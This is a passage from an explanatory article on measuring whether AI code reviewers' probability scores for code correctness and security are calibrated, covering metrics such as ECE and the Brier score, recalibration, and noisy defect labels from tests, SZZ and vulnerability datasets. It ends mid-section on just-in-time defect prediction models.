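# Can AI code reviewers give calibrated probabilities that code is correct or safe?

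## What AI code review does and what a calibrated probability is

Code review is the practice of checking a proposed change to a program before it joins a team's shared code. For most of its history, a colleague of the author did the checking, but AI code reviewers now do a growing share. They are language models, usually with tools for searching and running code, that examine a change and report suspected bugs and security weaknesses. Some also attach a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The usefulness of that number depends on which event it describes and how often that event happens among the cases that receive the same number.

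### How a change reaches the main code

A software project keeps its files in a repository, which records every version. A developer edits a separate copy of the files and submits the differences from the original. Programmers call this submission a pull request, a diff or a change. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. A reviewer comments on the change, the developer revises it, and once it has the required approvals, it merges into the main version. A bug or vulnerability that merges with the change is called an escaped defect.

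On teams where AI writes most of the code, the sequence has more layers and involves fewer people. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the sequence used by the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, a programming assistant. Before submission, the assistant runs the tests and a separate AI agent reads the change afresh. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each suspected bug, and a separate pass looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either the bug review or the security review blocks the merge. A classifier sets the number of people who must approve the change, from zero to two, based on its estimated risk. The checks then run again on the latest main code. Anthropic's own staff use the new version before customers get it, which leaves time to switch off or reverse whatever breaks.

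According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now also lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. The system is modeled on one Meta uses to merge low-risk changes.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) is a guide for companies that want to run OpenAI's code reviewer on their own servers. In this setup, the model receives a page of instructions, the repository's name, a list of the changed files, and the changed lines with five lines of context around them. It can also read the rest of the repository. It returns a structured list of specific problems, each with a title, an explanation, a location, a priority from 0 to 3, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also returns a verdict on the whole change, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect",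 with its own confidence score. A script then posts these scores on the pull request, where developers read them.

OpenAI's format defines only the range of the scores, not what share of the findings scored at 0.8 should be real. For the overall verdict, a score of 0.8 amounts to an 80% chance of a defect if the verdict is "patch is incorrect" but a 20% chance if it is "patch is correct", so anyone comparing changes has to convert the scores to the same event first.

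Other products return no number. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service for customers' repositories, agents each look for a different class of problem, and a verification step tests the candidates against the code's actual behavior. The service then tags the remaining problems as Important, Nit (a minor issue) or Pre-existing. If none remain, the developer sees a clean review, which is a notice that the service detected no issues. GitHub's Copilot reviewer labels comments High, Medium or Low. Such labels rank how much a problem would matter if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. Copilot's reviews now also include a judgment on whether the change is ready to approve, and administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the merge requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

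### Three claims that one number could describe

A "90%" on a code review might mean that a particular finding is real, or that the change contains a defect, whether or not anyone has identified it. If the review found no problems, an optimistic reader might take the number to mean that the codebase, all of the project's code after the merge, has no flaw that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI's record has a field for the finding and one for the change, but none for the codebase, which may be what a security officer most wants to know about.

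A reviewer can be right about the problems it reports and still miss others, so two standard measures are needed. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. A finding that is not a real problem is a false alarm. Measuring precision only requires judging each finding. Measuring recall requires knowing every problem in the code, including those nobody noticed, so researchers usually use code with known bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They acknowledge that when the reviewer reports something new, a set of known bugs cannot settle whether it is right.

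A reviewer with high recall can also raise many false alarms. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested four models on code that simulates trading strategies on past prices. Three of them caught every flawed program, but their false-alarm rates on clean programs differed by as much as 79 percentage points.

A reviewer whose findings are less reliable can still leave fewer defects in the changes it passes without comment. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain one defect each. A cautious reviewer comments on 4 changes and is right all four times, so its precision is 100%. But 6 of the 96 changes it passes are defective, or about 6%, compared with 10% with no review. A less cautious reviewer comments on 15 changes and is right on 9 of them, so its precision is 60%. Only 1 of the 85 changes it passes is defective, or about 1.2%.

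Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and that 31% of changes under 50 lines received at least one finding. The 1% figure does not cover the other 69% of these small changes, which came back clean. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. They name as a serious risk that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

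The claim about the codebase is harder still, partly because small chances accumulate. If every merged change has the 1.2% chance of a defect from the example, and defects occur independently, the chance of no defects is about 31% after 100 merges and about 0.3% after 500. The chance of having no security flaws is higher, because many defects are of no use to an attacker, but flaws already in old code reduce it. In TrueNAS, an early customer's project, Anthropic found that the code next to a change had a type mismatch that was silently wiping a cache of encryption keys on every sync. The bug was there before the change, and a reviewer that reads changes sees such code only when a change involves it or code near it.

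The probability that code is secure is also different from the probability that it works correctly. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies of confidence in generated code looked only at whether the code worked. Code can pass every functional test and still expose a password, so a confidence score that is reliable for functional correctness may be badly wrong about vulnerabilities.

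### Calibration, base rate and discrimination

Once the event is fixed, one can ask whether the probabilities are any good. The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 80% of them. One dry day does not make the forecast wrong, since the forecaster never said that rain was certain. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, give the formal version. Write *Y* = 1 when the event happens and *s* for the stated probability. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value of *s*,

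P(Y = 1 | stated probability = s) = s

An AI code reviewer's probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the changes it gives a 30% chance of being defective turn out to be defective, and the same holds for every other probability.

Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) explains that you can tell from calibrated predictions how many events will occur, but not which ones. If a team adds up a calibrated reviewer's defect probabilities for a month of changes, the total should match the number of defective changes. Höltgen also shows that for such totals to predict costs, the predictions must be calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. A reviewer whose defect probabilities are too low for payment code and too high for documentation can look calibrated on average, but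 a team that relies on it will still underestimate its losses.

The base rate is how often an event occurs in the population considered. For defective code changes, it is usually low. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) uses the histories of two large open-source projects, in which 8% and 13% of changes were labeled defective. If the base rate is 10%, a reviewer can be perfectly calibrated without reading any code by giving every change a 10% probability of being defective.

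Such a reviewer lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. A reviewer that gives every defective change a 51% probability of being defective and every clean change 49% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

### One hundred changes and two reviewers

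In this example, two reviewers rate the same 100 changes, 10 of which are defective. Reviewer A gives every change a 10% probability of being defective. Reviewer B gives 60% to 15 changes, of which 9 are defective. It gives 1/85 (about 1.2%) to each of the other 85, of which 1 is defective.

| Reviewer | Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% for all 100 changes | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
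| B | 60% for 15 changes, about 1.2% for 85 | 0 | about 0.046 | about 0.49 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common summary of calibration. To compute it, an analyst sorts the predictions into groups with similar scores, called bins, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of cases in which the event happened. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as a weighted average of the gaps. With *N* predictions in all, *n*ₘ of them in bin *m*, an average stated probability *c*ₘ and an observed frequency *o*ₘ, this is

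ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |oₘ − cₘ|

All of reviewer A's predictions fall in one bin, where the stated probability is 10% and the observed frequency is 10%. Reviewer B's predictions fall in two bins, one with a stated probability of 60% and an observed frequency of 9 out of 15, and the other with a stated probability of 1.2% and an observed frequency of 1 out of 85. The gap between stated probability and observed frequency is zero in every bin, so both reviewers have an ECE of 0.

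A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. Each bin is one point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are calibrated. The reviewer overstated the chance of the event if a point is below the diagonal and understated it if the point is above. Reviewer A has one point on the diagonal, and reviewer B has two. Guo and colleagues warn that the basic diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from a handful of cases. Some authors draw a histogram alongside it for this reason.

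The Brier score works on individual predictions and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For reviewer A, the 10 defective changes each cost (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 90 clean ones each cost 0.01. The sum is 9, and dividing by 100 gives 0.09. For reviewer B, the 15 changes at 60% contribute 9 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36 = 3.6, and the other 85 contribute about 0.99, nearly all of it from the single missed defect. The score is about 0.046. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes and is twice as large, as Silva Filho and colleagues note, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

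The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Lower scores are better. If a change has a 10% chance of being defective, stating 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while stating 0% gives 0.10 and stating 50% gives 0.25.

A raw Brier score is hard to judge without a reference point, because it depends heavily on the base rate. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compare it with the score of an unskilled forecaster who always states the base rate *r*. That forecaster scores *r*(1 − *r*), and the skill score is the fraction by which the reviewer improves on it:

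Skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / (r(1 − r))

With *r* = 0.1, the reference score is 0.09. Reviewer A is the unskilled forecaster, so its skill is 0. Reviewer B's skill is (0.09 − 0.046) / 0.09, or about 0.49, which means it removes about half of the error. A negative skill would mean the team would do better to ignore the reviewer and use the base rate. The correction matters most for rare events. If only 1% of changes introduce a vulnerability, a reviewer with no skill can get an impressive-looking Brier score of about 0.01 by always giving a probability of 1%.

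Reviewer B's skill is much higher than forecasters usually achieve. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats a skill of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for World Cup matches.

Why does the Brier score separate the two reviewers when ECE does not? The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it contains three parts, a split that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) still uses:

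Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*) and depends only on the changes themselves. Resolution reflects discrimination and measures how far the observed frequencies in the different groups lie from the base rate. Both reviewers have zero miscalibration and the same uncertainty, 0.09. Reviewer A does not distinguish between changes, so its resolution is 0. Reviewer B's resolution is about 0.044, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. A resolution of 0.09 would cancel the uncertainty, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes as perfect resolution. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) combines uncertainty and resolution into a single term, which penalizes predictors that are calibrated but discriminate poorly.

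Suppose the team has time to read 15 of the 100 changes closely. Both reviewers are calibrated, but only Reviewer B helps the team choose which changes to read. With Reviewer A, the team would have to choose at random and would find 1.5 defective changes on average. The 15 changes that Reviewer B rates most likely to be defective include 9 that are.

The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, so a reviewer with worse calibration can still get a better score than another if it separates good changes from bad ones more effectively. Someone who plans to act on the probabilities, for example by merging without human review every change with a stated defect risk below 2%, needs to see calibration measured separately.

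### How the choice of bins changes ECE

ECE depends on the analyst's choices, such as bin width. Wide bins can hide errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a reviewer might give 50 code changes a 2% probability of being defective and another 50 a 18% probability, when 5 in each group are defective. Every score is then wrong, since the true frequency in both groups is 10%. With ten bins of equal width, the groups fall in separate bins, each off by 8 percentage points, and ECE is 0.08. With five bins, both groups fall in the 0 to 20% bin, where the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 10%, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.096 in both cases, and the skill score is about −0.07, which is worse than giving every change the base rate of 10%.

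Narrow bins can instead make a well-calibrated reviewer look miscalibrated. If a reviewer gives 100 slightly different scores, all very close to 10%, and each bin holds only one change, the observed frequency in every bin is 0 or 1. The gaps between score and frequency average about 0.18, although the reviewer is as well calibrated as reviewer A. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds in simulations that the bias of the estimate depends on both the number of cases and the number of bins.

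The number of bins affects how much miscalibration is visible, as in a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920 reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues. With ten bins, the forecasts mildly underestimate the chance of rain at most levels. For example, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of the time. Five bins preserve the main pattern, but two bins hide most of it. More bins give more detail but noisier rates, so no single number of bins is correct.

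*V-ECE* (2026) notes that the placement of bins matters as well as their number. Analysts can give all bins the same width or put the same number of predictions in each. When only about one change in ten is defective, a sensible code reviewer will give most changes a defect probability under 10%, and with ten equal-width bins these all fall into the lowest one. That version of ECE cannot show the difference between 1% and 8%, which matters a great deal to a team deciding which changes may skip human review. Bins with equal numbers of predictions are narrower where most of the scores fall, so they show more detail there.

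*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that binned ECE tests a weaker property than true calibration, and that analysts can estimate binned ECE reliably only if they use few bins relative to the sample size. One rule it cites lets the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so ten times as many reviewed changes would justify only about twice as many bins.

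Small samples leave a lot of doubt even when the bins are sensible. Reviewer B's 9 defective changes out of 15 match its stated 60% exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 80%, so an ECE of 0 in a sample this small is partly luck.

### Platt scaling and the collapse to the base rate

If a reviewer's scores are systematically too high or too low, an analyst can correct them afterwards without touching the model. The most common method is Platt scaling, which passes each raw score through a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that always lands between 0 and 1. In the form that Guo and colleagues give, the corrected probability *q* is

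q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

where *z* is the model's raw output on the log-odds scale, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a stated probability *p*. The analyst takes a set of past cases whose outcomes are known, and which the model did not train on, and chooses the *a* and *b* that make those outcomes most likely. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 nothing changes. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.7, a stated 90% becomes about 60% and a stated 50% becomes about 33%, which would suit a reviewer that is too sure of itself. Temperature scaling, a popular simplification, keeps only the multiplier and drops *b*.

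Silva Filho and colleagues show that fitting a logistic curve directly to probabilities, without first converting them to log-odds, works well for underconfident scores but poorly for overconfident ones, and distorts scores that were already calibrated. For code, a single curve for a whole task may also be too coarse. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes ordinary Platt scaling as effective in many code-generation tasks but unreliable or unexplored where a model edits existing code.

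Even when it works, Platt scaling cannot add information that the raw scores lack. As long as *a* is positive, it keeps the changes in the same order. If the raw scores do not separate defective changes from clean ones, the best-fitting curve is flat.

For example, suppose a reviewer assigns a 90% probability of a defect to 50 of the changes and 50% to the rest, roughly at random, so that each half contains 5 defective changes. The raw scores are poor, with an ECE of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.49. Because both halves have the same defect rate, the best fit for the curve is *a* = 0 and *b* = ln(0.1 / 0.9), about −2.2, which gives every change a probability of exactly 10%. ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.09, but the skill score is 0 because the recalibrated reviewer, like reviewer A, gives every change the same 10%.

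Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" and encountered it when rescaling the confidence of code-writing models. Average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, although many of the rescaled measures had no skill. They therefore left ECE out of the rescaled results wherever the skill score was below 0.05, since a value near zero there would mean only that the curve matched the base rate.

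## Which outcomes count as correct or safe

ECE, the Brier score and Platt scaling all require past cases with a known outcome. No one can look at a merged change and be certain that it has no defect, so a team testing a reviewer's probabilities has to choose some recorded sign of a defect to use as the outcome. Each of the usual signs misses some defective changes and counts some sound ones as defective.

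| Recorded sign of a defect | Defects it misses | Sound code it counts as defective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code fails a test | Faults that no test exercises | Code that fails a wrong, flaky or overly strict test |
| The code differs from a reference fix | Faults that the reference fix shares | Correct code written another way |
| A later bug fix traces back to the change | Bugs that no one has found, fixed or linked to it | Changes that only moved or reformatted the faulty lines |
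| A revert or production incident | Mild faults, and faults that a further change repairs | Changes withdrawn for business reasons |
| A developer edits the code after a comment | Problems that drew no comment, or one the developer ignored | Code edited for style or to get approval |
| A confirmed vulnerability | Flaws that no one has found or reported | Code that the security fix changed for other reasons |
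| A failed attempt at formal proof | Faults outside the specification | Correct code whose proof is too hard to find |

### Tests and reference fixes

Many benchmarks for AI-written code count a solution as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen. The alternative is to compare it with a reference fix written by the project's developers. Spiess and colleagues prefer tests because an exact comparison rejects every correct solution that is written differently. They also warn that tests can be incomplete or wrong, and that some are flaky, meaning the same code sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *R+R* (2025), an audit of data for training models to repair vulnerabilities, found that some reference fixes were incomplete too.

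*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's 2026 audit of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which gives an idea of how common such faults are. The tasks come from the histories of real projects. A model reads a description of a feature and has to write a change that passes new tests without breaking what already works. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

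The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code and its test environment investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before consulting the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

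Most of the faults cause correct code to fail. Some tests require details that aren't in the task description, some descriptions omit requirements that the tests check, and other descriptions point toward the wrong behavior. Low-coverage tests instead let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review.

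If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions. Overly strict tests make a model that judges its own solutions accurately look overconfident, while weak tests make it look underconfident. These errors can offset each other, so a good calibration result on such a benchmark may be partly a coincidence. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro.

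### How SZZ traces a fix to the change that caused the bug

A project's history offers evidence that does not depend on tests. If developers later fix a bug, some earlier change introduced it, but the fix often doesn't identify which one. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) described a way to find that change automatically. The method, called SZZ after the authors' initials, became the standard source of labels for research on predicting defects.

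SZZ first looks for fixes by searching the messages that developers write with their changes for numbers that might refer to bug reports. Each possible link between a change and a bug report gets up to two points for the wording of the message, such as "bug 53784" or "fixed". It gets up to four more for evidence in the bug database, such as the report being marked as fixed or the bug being assigned to the author of the change. SZZ accepts a link that has at least two points from the database, or one from the database and at least one from the wording. The number 2004 in the message "Updated copyrights to 2004" scores zero, so SZZ doesn't link that change to a bug report.

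Next, SZZ finds the lines that the fix changed or deleted. In the original paper's example, the fix for bug 42233 changes lines 20 and 40 of Foo.java and deletes line 60. SZZ then uses the version-control system to find the earlier revision that last changed each line (in Git, the command is "git blame"). Line 20 was last changed on February 12, 2003, line 40 on May 23 and line 60 on June 10.

Finally, SZZ compares these dates with the date of the bug report, April 3. The May and June revisions came too late to have caused the bug, so SZZ drops them unless they were earlier attempts at a fix or there is separate evidence that they caused another bug. SZZ labels the remaining February revision as the cause.

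Each step can go wrong. The original study could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming tool, to a change. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, checked 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation and found that only about half of the changes SZZ identified as bug fixes really were, and that SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes. Some changes were wrongly identified because people file requests for improvements as bugs. For every 100 reports correctly labeled as bugs, another 74 were mislabeled.

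Even when the fix for a bug is known, tracing it back to the change that introduced the bug can produce errors. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) tested the SZZ tracing method on 1,115 fixes in which the developer had named the change at fault. The basic version had a precision of 39% and a recall of 69%, so most of the changes it identified had not introduced the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used the Linux kernel, whose developers have tagged fixes with the responsible change since 2013. On about 76,000 fixes, precision was 42% and recall was 58%. A variant that keeps only the most recent candidate raised precision to 59% but lowered recall to 45%.

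About 17% of the Linux fixes only add lines, such as a missing check, so SZZ has no older line to trace. In another 7%, the cause is in a different file from the fix. For example, one developer changed a constant shared by several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion, but missed one file. The later fix changed only that file, which the faulty change had not touched.

AI agents that can search the whole history do much better. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% precision and 71% recall on 1,500 Linux fixes. In one case, its agent traced a fault in a storage driver to a shared library that someone had rewritten four years before the fix. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compares methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. On Linux, the 2005 method scores 0.54, the best method of 2025 scores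 0.64, and their agent scores 0.81. These tests all start from known fixes, so the scores don't include any errors made in finding the fixes.

Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data had no significant effect on defect predictors, but wrong labels in the test data could significantly alter the results. Calibration is also measured on test data, so wrong labels there could distort the measurement.

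### Reverts, incidents and reactions to comments

A revert undoes a merged change, so it identifies that change directly. An incident report may also identify the change responsible. But developers often fix a bug with another change instead of a revert, and minor bugs rarely cause incidents. Developers also revert sound changes, for example when a product launch is rescheduled, and some incidents come from a faulty setting or a surge in traffic.

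Developers usually react to a comment long before any of these outcomes is known. Their reaction shows whether they were willing to act, which is only loosely related to whether the problem was real. A developer may accept a pointless suggestion to get an approval, or ignore a real bug because of a deadline. A clean review has no comments to react to, so developer reactions can't be used to test the probability attached to that review.

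### Bugs that surface after the outcome window

A team cannot wait forever for bugs to appear, so it usually counts only those that surface within a fixed period after the merge, called the outcome window. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 1,000 changes a 20% probability of being defective, and 200 of them are. If only 60% of the defects surface within the window, the team records 120 defective changes, or 12%. The reviewer then appears to overestimate the probability of a defect by 8 percentage points, although its 20% estimate was correct.

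If the team then recalibrates the reviewer on these labels, the probabilities will get worse. Platt scaling would move the 20% toward 12%. Changing the stated probability from 20% to 12% improves the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.106 when measured against the recorded outcomes, but worsens it from 0.160 to 0.166 when measured against the true outcomes.

False labels add a second distortion. Let *s* be the true probability of a defect in a group of changes, *t* the share of defective changes that the team records as defective, and *f* the share of sound changes that it wrongly records as defective. The observed frequency is then

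o = s·t + (1 − s)·f

With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, an accurate risk estimate of 80% corresponds to an observed rate of 49%, 20% to 16%, and 1% to 5.6%. The reviewer therefore appears to overestimate the risk of risky changes and underestimate the risk of safe ones. The error at the low end may matter more, since it affects which changes skip human review.

The groups stay in the same order as long as *t* is larger than *f*, so a reviewer can appear to rank changes sensibly even when the labels are too poor to test its calibration. This may help explain why mislabeling by basic SZZ did not considerably reduce the accuracy of defect predictors, a result that *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) recounts. Mislabeling by one SZZ variant did reduce it considerably.

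If a team finds bugs in 12% of changes within its tracking window, and 60% of buggy changes are discovered by then, dividing 12% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 20%. This correction works only if the team knows the 60% figure and it applies equally to every group of changes. The figure probably varies, because developers may look harder at changes the reviewer flagged and find those bugs sooner, while a subtle security flaw can stay hidden for years. Closely inspecting a sample of changes can help estimate the share of bugs missed. A longer window also catches more bugs, but the team may have replaced the model it wanted to test by the time the window closes.

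The team could instead define the event as "someone traces a bug to this change within six months". For that event, 12% is the right answer and easy to check, but it is not the probability that the change is defective. The difference can be large. Herbold and colleagues studied datasets that use SZZ and a six-month window to decide which files in a software release are defective. For every file the datasets correctly labeled as defective, they wrongly labeled at least one other and missed about two defective files.

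### Confirmed vulnerabilities

For security flaws, researchers can start from CVE, a public register of known vulnerabilities. According to *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026), for most datasets researchers find the fix for each registered vulnerability and label every function (a named block of code) that the fix changed as vulnerable before the fix and safe after it.

Vulnerability datasets can mislabel functions. A fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, rebuilt the old version and found that only one contained the flaw, which let the program write past the end of a block of memory. The fix only added debugging messages to the other three.

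Labeling errors are common in vulnerability datasets. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft and colleagues (2023) checked 70 "vulnerable" labels from each of several datasets and judged 80% correct in Devign, 54% in BigVul and 29% in D2A. In BigVul, nearly half of the errors came from misidentified fixes, and the rest from cleanup or unrelated edits. D2A takes its labels from static analysis warnings that disappeared after a presumed bug fix, and more than 97% of those warnings were in the tool's least reliable class.

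Zhang and Chen conducted a much larger audit of all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. AI agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in the old version of the code, then ran the same input on the fixed version. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0%, left 22.3% undecided and could not test the remaining 1.5%. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 581 without knowing the agents' decisions and agreed with at least 90% of them in every group. Five existing vulnerability detectors all scored worse against the corrected labels on both datasets tested. However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.0, and a code reviewer built on a related model might make the same mistakes and so look better calibrated than it is.

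Estimates of label accuracy vary widely, even for the same dataset. For BigVul, Croft and colleagues found 54% of the labels correct, but Ouchebara and Dupont cite an audit that found 25%. Zhang and Chen report that Risse and colleagues found 39 actual vulnerabilities in a sample of 100. The samples are small, and the auditors also used different criteria. Croft and colleagues asked whether the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability and counted doubtful cases as correct. Zhang and Chen accepted any real flaw in the function, even one not in the report.

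Whether a function is safe also depends on the code around it. A function that copies text without checking its length is harmless if every caller checks the length first. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) conclude in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that without this context, it is almost always impossible to tell whether a function is vulnerable. A reviewer that reads the whole repository could therefore be right to assign a low probability of vulnerability to a function that looks dangerous in isolation.

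"Safe" labels are even less reliable. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) notes that historical reports supply labels only for vulnerable code, and that researchers treat the rest as safe. In the C and C++ part of Ouchebara and Dupont's own dataset, 93% of the "safe" functions are ones that a fix did not change, and they acknowledge that some may contain unknown flaws. Across the three datasets that Zhang and Chen audited, about 10% of the distinct functions labeled vulnerable also appear with a "safe" label.

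A failed attack does not prove that code is safe, because the attacker may have tried the wrong input. Before rejecting a "vulnerable" label, Zhang and Chen required evidence that the attack had reached the disputed code and that their tools could have detected the flaw. They also required a reason in the source code why the label was wrong.

### When "correct" has no agreed answer

Sometimes the developers have not settled what the code should do. Suppose a shop asks for a report of "orders from the last month". One programmer includes the past 30 days, and another the previous calendar month. The correct version depends on what the shop meant, which a reviewer cannot determine from the request alone. OpenAI traces many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro to this kind of gap. The task descriptions come from projects where contributors and maintainers worked out the details in long discussions,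 and the descriptions may omit what they agreed.

Experts also disagree about finished code. According to Zhang and Chen, two research teams judged the same 70 functions from BigVul and agreed on only 77%. A dataset that keeps just one verdict per case hides this disagreement and can make a sensible probability look wrong. Suppose three out of five maintainers would call each of 100 changes defective, and the reviewer gives each change a 60% probability of being defective. Every majority verdict is "defective", so the reviewer's probabilities appear to be 40 percentage points too low. If the team keeps the individual votes, it can see that the 60% matches the share of maintainers who saw a defect.

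### What a formal proof leaves uncertain

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. Tests try only some inputs, so a proof is much stronger evidence. But someone has to write the specification, and it may not match what users need. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

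A proof also depends on assumptions about the environment in which the program runs. To find the middle of a list, a program might add the first and last positions and divide by two. This is correct if whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, but many programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. If the sum exceeds that limit, the result is wrong, even though the proof is valid under its assumptions. For security, the specification may leave out the attacker's method. For example, a password check can be proven to accept only the right password, but an attacker may still be able to time its answers and learn how many of the first characters in a guess are correct.

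The probability for a proven change should therefore describe these remaining risks. If the specification has a 95% chance of capturing what users need, and the assumptions about the environment have an independent 98% chance of holding, the chance that both are true is about 93%.

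## Probabilities from models that predict defective changes

Long before language models reviewed code, researchers trained statistical models to estimate how likely a new change was to introduce a bug. They call this just-in-time defect prediction because the models make the estimate when the author submits the change. Each probability applies to the whole change rather than to a specific problem in it. Researchers can compare thousands of these probabilities with recorded outcomes. *KG-Commit* (2026) notes that these outcomes usually come from the SZZ algorithm.

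### From a change to a probability

A just-in-time model learns from a project's past changes. Traditionally, each change becomes a row of numbers, called features, with a label of defective or clean. In *DeepJIT*, Hoang, Dam and colleagues list the features an earlier study used and the reasons for them. Some describe size, such as the number of lines added, since adding more code creates more chances for mistakes. Others count the files and directories touched, because scattered changes tend to have more defects than focused ones. Some describe the files' history, including how many developers have edited them and how recently. Others measure the author's experience, since novices' changes are more likely to be defective. The last group describes the review, where a short discussion or a quick approval suggests more risk. These review features exist only after people have reviewed the change,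 so a model that needs them cannot give a probability at submission.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to turn features into a probability. Training gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the log-odds of a defect. Suppose a model uses only the number of lines added, and its predicted odds double with every tenfold increase. If a 10-line change has a 5% chance of being defective, a 100-line change has about 9.5% and a 1,000-line change about 17%.

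*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* tested models that predict defective changes in 2013, on six open-source and five commercial projects. On average, the models classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of the changes that introduced defects. A team using them could find 35% of the defective changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change. These results show how well the models classify and rank changes, but they don't test whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

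### Calibration of three models on Qt and OpenStack

Shahini and colleagues measured the calibration of three published models. LApredict is a logistic regression on the number of lines added. DeepJIT is a neural network that takes the changed lines and the commit message as input instead of a list of features. CodeBERT4JIT does the same with CodeBERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of code and text.

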